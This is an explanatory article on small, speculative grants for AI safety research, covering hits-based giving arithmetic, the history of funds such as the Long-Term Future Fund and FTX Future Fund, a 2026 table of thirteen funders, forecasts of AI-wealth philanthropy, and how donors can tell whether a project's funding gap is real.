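# Small, speculative grants for AI safety research: who gives them and how neglected projects are found and judged

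## What a small speculative grant is and where the practice came from

A small speculative grant is a grant of up to about $150,000 for work whose success is unlikely or hard to predict. The recipient is usually one person, or a group too new to have results. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Donors in the field have used these grants to pay for experiments, months of independent study, workshops and the first weeks of new organisations.

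Size alone does not make a grant speculative. A $100,000 renewal for a well-known institute is small and fairly safe, while a large foundation can put several million dollars into a project that is unlikely to succeed. The $150,000 ceiling is a convention, though it is consistent with funders' practice. When EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it expected grants to be typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. EA Funds is a set of donor-supported funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

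The smallest grants mostly pay for computing. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, reported in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that its early programme made 77 grants totalling a little over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most of the money went on processor time and credits for commercial AI models, typically a few hundred dollars for someone testing a model or repeating a published experiment. For grants this small, BlueDot asks only that the work is already under way, that a specific cost is holding it up, and that there is a reason to think it matters.

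Another kind of small grant pays a salary. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list of lightly fictionalised applications that the Long-Term Future Fund (also part of EA Funds) narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a request for six months' pay to continue independent safety research. Here the donor pays for a person's time, which may lead to a paper, a job at a laboratory or no identifiable result.

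The third case is a first $25,000 for a pilot organisation. EA Funds thinks a grant of that size often decides whether a pilot runs at all, because the would-be founder is choosing between months of uncertain fundraising and a safe job. Outcomes also vary most in this case, since the pilot may close within the year or grow into an institution that employs dozens of people.

Large foundations make few grants this small, in large part because of the staff time involved. Checking a person's references takes about as long for a $30,000 grant as for a $3 million one. In its *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that its 2017 scheme for individuals gave out £600 per hour of staff work, compared with roughly £20,000 at Open Philanthropy, then the main foundation in the field.

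### Some terms, with an early example

In March 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new charity that offered administrative and technical help to researchers studying threats to humanity's survival. Its founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. According to the fund's *March 2017* (2017), it gave all the money it had, and two other pools of donor money covered the rest.

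Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation could use well now. For Critch's project it was presumably about $50,000, and none was left once the other donors had paid. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If those donors would have paid the full $50,000 anyway, the fund's $14,838 did little for the new charity, and its main effect was whatever the donors did with the money they saved. The fund's manager admitted to doing little to check whether someone else would pay, reasoning that the fund was a natural first funder for a new venture to approach.

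The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will support a project. Funders rarely have a true figure for this, so they use scores. At the Long-Term Future Fund, evaluators scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund supported those whose average cleared a threshold. The bar changes with the money available, so the same proposal can succeed one year and fail the next.

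A regrantor is someone who receives a budget from donors and makes grants from it using their own judgement. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers a grant for people who have no charity of their own, so they can get money from donors who can or will fund only registered charities.

### Hits-based giving

The usual justification for accepting so much failure is hits-based giving, the idea that most grants will achieve little but a few large successes should make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He wrote that the foundation was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* includes Karnofsky's example: a $1 million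 grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is worth the same as a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

Karnofsky argued that philanthropists should expect to find many of their best opportunities among long shots. Philanthropists don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can tolerate failures that a government or company cannot. An idea with strong evidence and expert agreement probably already has funding. Venture capital follows a similar pattern, with many losses and a few enormous gains.

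A funder looking for hits cannot require strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts, because each of those rules would have excluded some of the best grants in history. Karnofsky preferred to let the person who knew a subject best decide, and to attach few conditions. Karnofsky also wanted the foundation to hesitate over any project that looked like a natural fit for another funder, since that funder would either pay for it soon or had already turned it down for good reason.

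The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the research behind the contraceptive pill. He picked these successes in hindsight, without counting the failures, and they involved far more than one small grant. Within the year, Peter Wildeford (2016) asked *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to answer the question.

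Coefficient Giving now states the doctrine more cautiously. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants even when a riskier one looks better on paper. It also declines to fund a project if it cannot tell what success would look like. That condition is hard to reconcile with a six-month stipend for someone still looking for a research question.

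### A portfolio of 100 grants

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $30,000, for a total of $3 million. That grant size is realistic, since the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants, 18 of them to individuals, with a median of $30,000.

A grant's score is the good it does divided by the good the same money would have done at the funder's bar, so a grant that only matches the bar scores 1 and a failure scores 0. A fund that makes 100 grants of $30,000 each needs 100 points to break even. If 99 grants fail, the last must score 100, which means its $30,000 must do as much good as $3 million would have done at the bar. If two succeed and 98 fail, the two must average 50. Modest results lower this requirement a little. If 20 of the other 98 score 0.5 each, they add 10 points and the two successes must average 45.

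A score of 100 sounds absurd for a stipend but is easier to imagine for the first grant to an organisation. Suppose the organisation later spends $10 million from other donors and does as much good with it as $14 million would have done at the bar. The surplus is $4 million. If there was a 75% chance that nobody would have started the organisation without the first $30,000, the grant's share of that surplus is $3 million, which is 100 times its cost. Failing to subtract the later $10 million is a common way to overstate the value of an early grant.

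The result depends heavily on the 75% figure. At 25%, the grant scores 33, so the fund needs three such successes instead of one. The Centre for Effective Altruism made an estimate that low for its 2017 round, judging that about a quarter of the projects would not have happened at all without its money. The rest would have gone ahead with less time, because the applicants would have found other funding, taken paid work or gone into debt.

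Luck matters too, and much more for a donor who makes only a few grants. The figures below assume that each grant has the same independent chance of being a hit and that the other grants achieve nothing.

| Chance that a grant is a hit | Score each hit needs for the fund to break even on average | Chance of no hit in 100 grants | Chance of no hit in 10 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 90% |
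| 2% | 50 | 13% | 82% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.6% | 60% |

A fund with excellent judgement and a 2% hit rate will still, about one time in eight, get no hits from $3 million of grants. A private donor who makes ten grants should expect no hits. Those grants may be just as good on average as the fund's, but it will be almost impossible to tell from their results.

The calculation also leaves out harm, because it scores the worst outcome as 0. A badly run campaign can set back the cause it serves, and one grant that scores −50 would cancel one of the two hits. Coefficient Giving therefore looks at the worst plausible case as well as the best. Evaluation also takes staff time. The 2017 scheme was expected to take about 840 staff hours for 22 grants, or 38 hours each, though much of that was for setting it up. At the same rate, 100 grants would take one person roughly two years.

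The illustration's most important assumptions, which arithmetic cannot establish, are that hits of this size exist in the pool of applicants and that the fund does not reject them for looking odd.

### From the first funds to 2026

Before 2017 there was little money to give. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), AI Impacts roughly estimated spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an explicit safety programme. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had led to much of the smaller technical work, but this was largely in universities, and people outside them had few places to apply for funding.

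The Long-Term Future Fund and Effective Altruism Grants began to fill that gap in 2017. Effective Altruism Grants offered individuals up to £100,000 each, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* capped the scheme's budget at £500,000 for the year. Its organisers believed that many good projects were held up for lack of sums that were too small for a foundation to notice and too numerous for private donors to assess. They received 722 applications, rejected 413 at first reading, interviewed 63 people and chose 22, initially allocating £369,924. They referred another 11 to Open Philanthropy.

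These operations had little money in reserve. Midway through the Long-Term Future Fund's round of early 2019, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks. The round's grants totaled $875,150. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid out nearly that much every month on average. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues count 327 grants worth $12.16 million in that period.

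Cryptocurrency drove much of the boom. In 2021 an anonymous holder gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund opened with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. By June it had committed $132 million in 262 grants and investments. About $20 million of that was for AI, three times what the whole safety field had spent in 2016.

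The FTX Future Fund also made regranting a large-scale practice. It started with 21 regrantors, who typically had $250,000 to a few million dollars each to spend within about six months. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* says the fund wanted people with grant ideas that a central team was likely to miss. Across the whole fund, 119 of the 262 grants were for less than $50,000, and those 119 came to only about $2 million in total.

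FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on the 10th. They wrote in an open letter, reported in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Some recipients had planned their year around money that never came. Others had been paid and now feared that the bankruptcy would force them to return the money. For an individual living on a stipend, this is a very different risk from a research project failing, and hits-based giving had not addressed it.

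The shortage led the Long-Term Future Fund to raise its funding threshold, which had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5, to 2.9 by August 2023. Lawrence Chan, who had evaluated a batch of safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the fund could use another $2–3 million. His views are reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal for donations to the fund and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund. Such appeals have an obvious reason to stress good projects going unfunded, but the higher threshold did change who received grants. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, withdrew from several kinds of work, and groups in those areas had to look elsewhere for money.

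Money returned in 2025 and 2026, this time from the AI industry. *Closing the LTFF*, written by the Long-Term Future Fund's managers as they wound the fund up in 2026, contrasts the few AI safety grantmakers of 2017 with the several high-volume programmes now running. It also describes wide interest in how to give away billions of dollars from AI company employees. BlueDot's rapid grants, which numbered 77 at an earlier count, had reached 1,359 and $4.3 million on its *Grants* page. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. It built the Transformative AI Fund to prepare for this increase, and the fund opened with about $1 million.

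## Who funds AI safety at the end of 2026

Thirteen funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The total is the sum of the estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November by Manifund, a website where people publicly post funding proposals. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving. Funds that specialise in small grants account for about 2%.

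The thirteen funders below are ranked roughly by grant size. The averages are total money divided by number of grants, so a few very large grants can raise them far above what most recipients get.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Typical grant | Can strangers apply? | Can donors join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | $1.7m on average | Yes, to certain programmes | Yes, from $250,000 a year |
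| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Not published | No | No |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m | Not published | Only in occasional calls | Yes, from $100,000 |
| Astralis Foundation, a British pooled fund | Not published | $100m | About $2m on average | Rarely | Yes |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | $100,000 to $15m | By email, usually without a reply | No |
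| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | $550,000 on average in 2026 | Yes | No open route |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | $10m | $20m | $370,000 on average | Only in occasional calls | No |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform shared by several donors | $0 | $45m | No set size | Yes | Yes, from about $50,000 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | About $100,000 for grants made through Manifund | No | No formal route |
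| GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin | Not published | $10m | No set size | Yes | Yes, as co-funders |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m, as the Long-Term Future Fund | $4m | $10,000 to $150,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | $42,000 on average in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | Under $10,000 | $11m | $3,000 for a project, $59,000 for a career change | Yes | No |

Six of these funders accept general applications from anyone: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, the GTR fund, the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund and BlueDot. Together they expect to give $142 million, or 8% of the total. A donor with $20,000 also has few options, mainly Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund.

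### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

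It has two reasons to hurry. Its staff think AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors, and want organisations to have time to hire and plan so that they can use the new money well.

In March Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, was less sure of such a rise, and warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. Helping to create a new organisation takes much more staff time per dollar at first than renewing an existing grant, and he preferred long-term growth to a high total for the year.

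The $351 million for 2025 and the $409 million in the table cover different things. The $351 million is Coefficient's own count of its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). The $409 million is Manifund's total from two public lists of grants: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so some of the grants on the second list may have little to do with AI.

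The public lists are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving counts more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone in 2025, while the list for its entire AI fund shows 189. The $351 million figure is better for measuring growth because Coefficient reports 2024 and 2026 on the same basis.

Much of the growth is in very large grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, which means trying to make AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three.

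Decisions have become faster too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he is setting up. BlueDot also takes 12 days on average to decide on a career grant, which is usually for less than $100,000.

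Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind on 9 September to find people who will start new organisations. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* describes a public call for founders, backed by talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder, and lists initiatives Coefficient would like to see. According to Manifund, there are three levels of funding: $200,000 to $2 million to begin with, then $2 million to $20 million, then $20 million to $200 million or more.

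Tailwind's grants therefore start just above the usual ceiling for a small speculative grant. In the same month, Coefficient handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot gives grants of up to $200,000, which is Tailwind's minimum, and introduces some recipients to Coefficient for further funding. A $50,000 grant to test an idea would now most likely come from BlueDot.

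Berger's March letter gives MATS, a research training programme, as an example of a project that grew after an early grant. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. That programme became MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff and now takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year.

### The other large foundations

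The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, could already be the second-largest funder of AI safety, but the evidence is thin. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its term for work on biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. Manifund guesses that the total for the year will be $250 million, and some of that will go to work many people would not call AI safety.

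Much of the funding the OpenAI Foundation has announced in detail is for causes other than AI safety. It is putting more than $125 million into scientific datasets for medicine (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). It is giving a further $50 million to 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The foundation has no application process for AI safety work.

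Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The $200 million expected from it in 2026 was a target on a recruitment page that it has since taken down. In a later job advertisement, Longview said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

The figures for Macroscopic and Astralis are probably too high. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million this year across all its interests, which include AI and animal welfare. Astralis, which funds work in Europe and Asia, said in an August advertisement that it planned to "mobilize" about $100 million by the end of 2026 and aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027. This suggests that the 2026 figure is at least partly money raised rather than granted.

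Neither foundation is easy to apply to, but they sometimes invite proposals. In the autumn they ran a joint call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for projects on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. It offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised final decisions within eight weeks. The deadline was 23 October.

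### Medium and small grants

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz joined him for its main 2026 round. The fund's part-time recommenders expected to distribute $14–28 million but recommended $63 million across 115 grants. The average grant, about $550,000, is more than most individuals and first-time founders seeking small grants need, but the fund also makes fast grants between rounds.

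Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a way for donors to share evaluators and split the cost of grants they all want to make. Donors pay a 5% fee on top. Lightcone Commons has decided its first round, for which it had expected about $45 million in grants, and it takes applications continuously.

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund almost alone. It pools money from several donors to fill urgent funding gaps. The fund has no application form. Manifund suggests posting a proposal on Manifund's site, where the fund made 28 grants averaging about $99,000 in the first ten months of 2026. The fund's total is uncertain. Manifund reports $40 million for 2026 in its bulletin, based on private communications, but estimates $25 million in its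 separate grants database.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mostly supports university research. It closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had announced no winners by 1 November.

The GTR AI Safety Fund opened in September with €50 million from the German investor Jan Beckers, which it plans to spend over three to seven years. It accepts proposals of one to three pages from individuals and young organisations, and aims to give a first answer within 21 days. For a fund of its size, it is unusually willing to support people without institutional backing.

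BlueDot has grown fastest among the funders that make small grants. Besides its rapid grants, it had made 95 career transition grants worth $5.7 million by 1 November, according to Manifund. The career grants were 7% of the total by number but 62% by value, because they pay for months of someone's living costs. BlueDot has also begun making seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects and organisations, but has not published a total for them.

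The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, then only 20 in 2025, while the field's total funding rose steeply. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and had published no grants by 1 November.

Several smaller programmes are missing from the table. Some offer computing instead of cash. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the AI company's training service for research on models that anyone can download. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines money with computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. Its grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and its latest call closed on 31 October. Another programme, grantmaking.ai, split $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants in a single round that closed in July.

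### Public money

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research around the world. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 for full proposals and chose 60, or about one in 13 of all applications.

Only part of the project's £27 million is public money. Government agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia contribute, as do Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million. An equal split of the whole pool among the 60 winners would have given each £450,000. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT, physicists at Stanford, and Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. An independent researcher with a six-month plan would compete with large academic teams.

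American public funders are even less suited to making small, speculative grants. AI Forge, run jointly by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, makes awards of about $1.5 million for a year of research led by a US university.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 54% of the $1.85 billion that the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview together account for 78%. The four funds that most clearly specialise in small and early grants (BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) expect to give $33 million between them, or 1.8% of the total.

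That figure covers only the specialised funds, so the share of all money given in small grants could be somewhat higher. Coefficient's smallest listed grant is $12,000, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund often gives around $100,000. Small funds have a much larger share of the number of grants. BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, while Coefficient's public lists show 88 for the year. Most people who get a grant in this field probably get it from a small fund.

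Adding up the table's rows counts some money more than once. Zhang's fund supplied $2.8 million of the $7 million that moved through Manifund by November, and that money appears in both rows. About $2 million of the Transformative AI Fund's $4 million is the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, which it paid into Lightcone Commons. In 2025, Coefficient granted BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and some of BlueDot's grants presumably come out of that. If all of BlueDot's money came from Coefficient, the small-grant funds would have about $17 million of their own, or 1% of the total.

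Double counting changes Coefficient's share very little, but the accuracy of the estimates for other funders matters more. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis give half of the amounts estimated in the table, Coefficient's share rises to about 65%. But Coefficient's $1 billion consists of commitments, some of which it will pay over two or three years, so its payments in 2026 are probably lower.

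The field looks even more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by organisation. Moskovitz is Coefficient's main funder. He also provided $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn provided $34 million for the same Survival and Flourishing Fund round and offered $10 million for the Lightcone Commons round. An applicant turned down by one of these organisations can try another, but may be asking for the same person's money.

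### The money that AI wealth could bring

The estimate EA Funds cites of an extra $37–100 billion a year for all causes comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of wealth and assumed that their owners would want to spend 10% a year.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $220 billion when Ransohoff wrote in May. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, their pledges come to about $90 billion. Ransohoff put the employees' charitable holdings, including Anthropic's matching contributions, at $60 billion. These three pools total $370 billion, and a tenth of that is $37 billion. If both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year, the result is $111 billion, which is rounded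 down to give the upper figure.

Most critics accept the arithmetic but dispute the 10%. In Asterisk's debate *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give away about 1% or 1.5% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes a similar figure, 1.2% of assets, from Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly. It also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who found almost no major billionaires besides MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently spent 10% or more. At 1.2%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year.

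That figure is probably too low, because most of the $370 billion is not an ordinary private fortune. The OpenAI Foundation's stake already belongs to a nonprofit. Many employees' shares are going into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later. For each pool, the calculation below uses a rate of giving closer to that of such donors in the past.

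| Pool | Value in May 2026 | At Ransohoff's 10% | At a rate typical of the type of donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | $22bn | $11bn, at the 5% minimum for private foundations |
| Anthropic founders | $90bn | $9bn | $1.1bn, at 1.2% |
| Anthropic employees | $60bn | $6bn | $12bn, at 20% for donor-advised funds |
| **Total** | **$370bn** | **$37bn** | **$24bn** |

The result is still several times the critics' figure, but half of it depends on the employees. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, point out that the law does not require donor-advised funds to pay anything out, and that a substantial part of what they pay goes to other donor-advised funds. Reich adds that some accounts sit untouched for decades despite the average of 15–20%. The law does not yet require the OpenAI Foundation to pay out 5% either, because it is technically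 a public charity, although Berger suspects that this will change.

Berger calls 10% "not a crazy assumption" but thinks the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. Reich also thinks the estimate could be too low, because donors who believe that AI will soon end material scarcity have good reason to give their money away before it does.

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November gave some of this wealth a market price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the company's planned charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its match of those pledges at about $136 billion at the sale price of $83 a share. The founders' pledges would add $112 billion. Including the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its May value, the total is about $468 billion, and 10% of that per year is $47 billion.

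Hardly any of that money is available yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November for many of theirs. The company has given no timetable for its own fund. Its share filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could enforce them in court.

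It is even harder to say how much would go to AI safety. CGD, a think tank that works on global poverty, argues that much of the money should go to the world's poorest people. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) built a scenario in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders aim to give AI safety $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028. In that scenario, the field could use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money well, because it would have too few people and organisations to spend more. That limit looks too low, because Coefficient expects to commit more than that in 2026, though partly for later years. Still, nearly $7 billion would be far more than the field has handled before.

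The new money may not make the field less concentrated. Reich says rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their fortunes in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff. The simplest way to do all three is to give through an organisation such as Coefficient. But Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his, partly because the OpenAI Foundation makes its own decisions.

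All of these forecasts depend on AI companies' share prices. In September Berger estimated the likely increase at about $40 billion a year, but Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Berger assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case old and new donors would have to cut back at the same time. One commenter thought this might matter less because money for AI safety would also be worth much less if AI had stalled.

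## Telling whether a gap is real

An unfunded project may be a real gap, but it may also be one that several well-informed people have looked at and declined, or one that someone else is about to fund. A donor considering a small speculative grant usually can't tell which from the proposal. Finding out why the project has no funding is often quicker than judging the work itself, and the reason changes how the donor should judge the work.

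### Why the project has no money

The applicant knows the most about the project's funding situation but also has the strongest reason to present it favourably. A donor can ask for a list of every funder approached, with dates, amounts and replies, and for permission to contact them. The donor should also ask what the applicant will do without the grant. Someone who would still do the work at weekends needs the money less than someone with a job offer about to expire. The donor can then read the funders' published rules, which takes minutes. Calls to other funders come last because they use up other people's time.

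| Why the project lacks money | Evidence for this explanation | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| It is too small for a large funder | Only large funders have seen it | To the applicant: which small funds have you tried? |
| It is too new for funders to know about | The applicant has hardly applied anywhere | To a grantmaker in the area: have you heard of this? |
| It falls outside a funder's legal or reputational limits | The funder publishes an exclusion, or liked the work and still refused | To the funder: would you pay another group to do the same work? |
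| It is waiting in a queue | The applicant applied recently and has a decision date | To the applicant: what happens if the money comes three months late? |
| A funder judged it and said no | The refusal followed an interview or reference check | To the funder: was the problem the idea, the person or the price? |

A project's small size was a better explanation for its lack of funding in 2017 than it is now. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund all take small requests from strangers, so an applicant who has tried none of them hasn't yet shown that a gap exists. A donor may help that applicant most by sending a link to an application form.

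A large foundation's silence is weak evidence about a project's merit, because the foundation may never have considered the project. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Large funders also overlook projects. Open Philanthropy, for example, once learned of a planned overview of a year's AI safety research from a public post, and then decided to recommend $5,000 for it.

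Legal and reputational limits produce some of the clearest gaps. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that its staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative policy groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round left similar gaps. The head of the company that runs it acknowledged that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go forward. When an institution blocks a project that evaluators liked, their approval still counts in the project's favor, but a donor should ask what the objection was, because the donor may share it.

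A gap caused by a wait for funding is real only if the delay does damage. The same fund closed its main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, which is too long a wait for a person with two months of savings. Pollard describes nonprofits hoping for money from Anthropic employees, much of which cannot arrive before spring. A grant that keeps a team together until then could be very valuable. But donors who always respond to emergencies will see more of them, and Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, warns against giving people a reason to hold back a request until it is urgent.

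Applicants often don't know why a funder rejected them. Linchuan Zhang, who worked part-time at the Long-Term Future Fund for a few months, writes in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that applicants commonly believed the fund did not support their subject or country, though this was rarely true. When the fund declined a proposal after seriously considering it, the usual reason was doubt about whether the applicant could do that particular project. Zhang also thought detailed feedback was rarely worth a grantmaker's time, and many applicants therefore never learned of this doubt.

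A donor may do better by asking the funder directly. Basnak, who works on effective giving at Coefficient, says its policy is not to publish assessments of individual grantees, but staff have often discussed them with interested donors. In effective giving, at least, a partial grant from Coefficient does not mean it thinks more money would do little. It also helps to ask how long the funder spent on the proposal, because a refusal after ten minutes may only mean that nobody had time to assess it properly.

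### What an hour of attention costs

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser advertised jobs on Coefficient's AI teams and said he expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $30 million and about 1,800 working hours, a grantmaker directs roughly $17,000 an hour. In the ten hours spent on a $25,000 request, they would, on average, have directed $167,000 elsewhere, nearly seven times the size of the request.

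That comparison counts dollars moved, but a funder cares about how much good those dollars do. Suppose the grantmaker's average grant does 1.5 times as much good as the same money at the funding bar. Each hour of the grantmaker's time then produces a surplus over the bar worth about $8,300. A $25,000 grant would have to do 4.3 times as much good as money at the bar to justify ten hours, but only 1.3 times as much to justify one.

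So the calculation is mainly an argument against long investigations of small requests, and a much weaker one against funding them. If the worst outcome is a wasted $25,000, three hours of checking cost as much as the mistake they might prevent. Zhang adds that most borderline proposals are borderline because they don't matter much either way, and that further work seldom changes the decision. Stein-Perlman argues that where evaluators are scarce, a funder who insists on a serious investigation every time will miss some great opportunities. He makes an exception for projects that could do real harm, where the possible loss is much larger than the grant.

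The $17,000 figure rests on assumptions that often fail. It is an average, and a small request may not take up an average hour. If the grantmaker would have spent that hour polishing a renewal that was certain to pass, almost nothing is lost. The calculation also treats money that isn't granted this year as gone. Muehlhauser says that it usually sits in an account for another year, so the actual loss is the harm done by a year's delay, which is large for someone who expects transformative AI very soon and smaller for others.

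The figure applies only to people who move that much money. The Transformative AI Fund has one employee and moves $4 million a year, or about $2,200 per working hour. Ten hours at that rate comes to $22,000, a little less than the $25,000 request. A private donor with $50,000 to give and 40 free hours moves $1,250 per hour. A donor like this can justify the time to read the applicant's old papers and call two referees when a Coefficient grantmaker can't.

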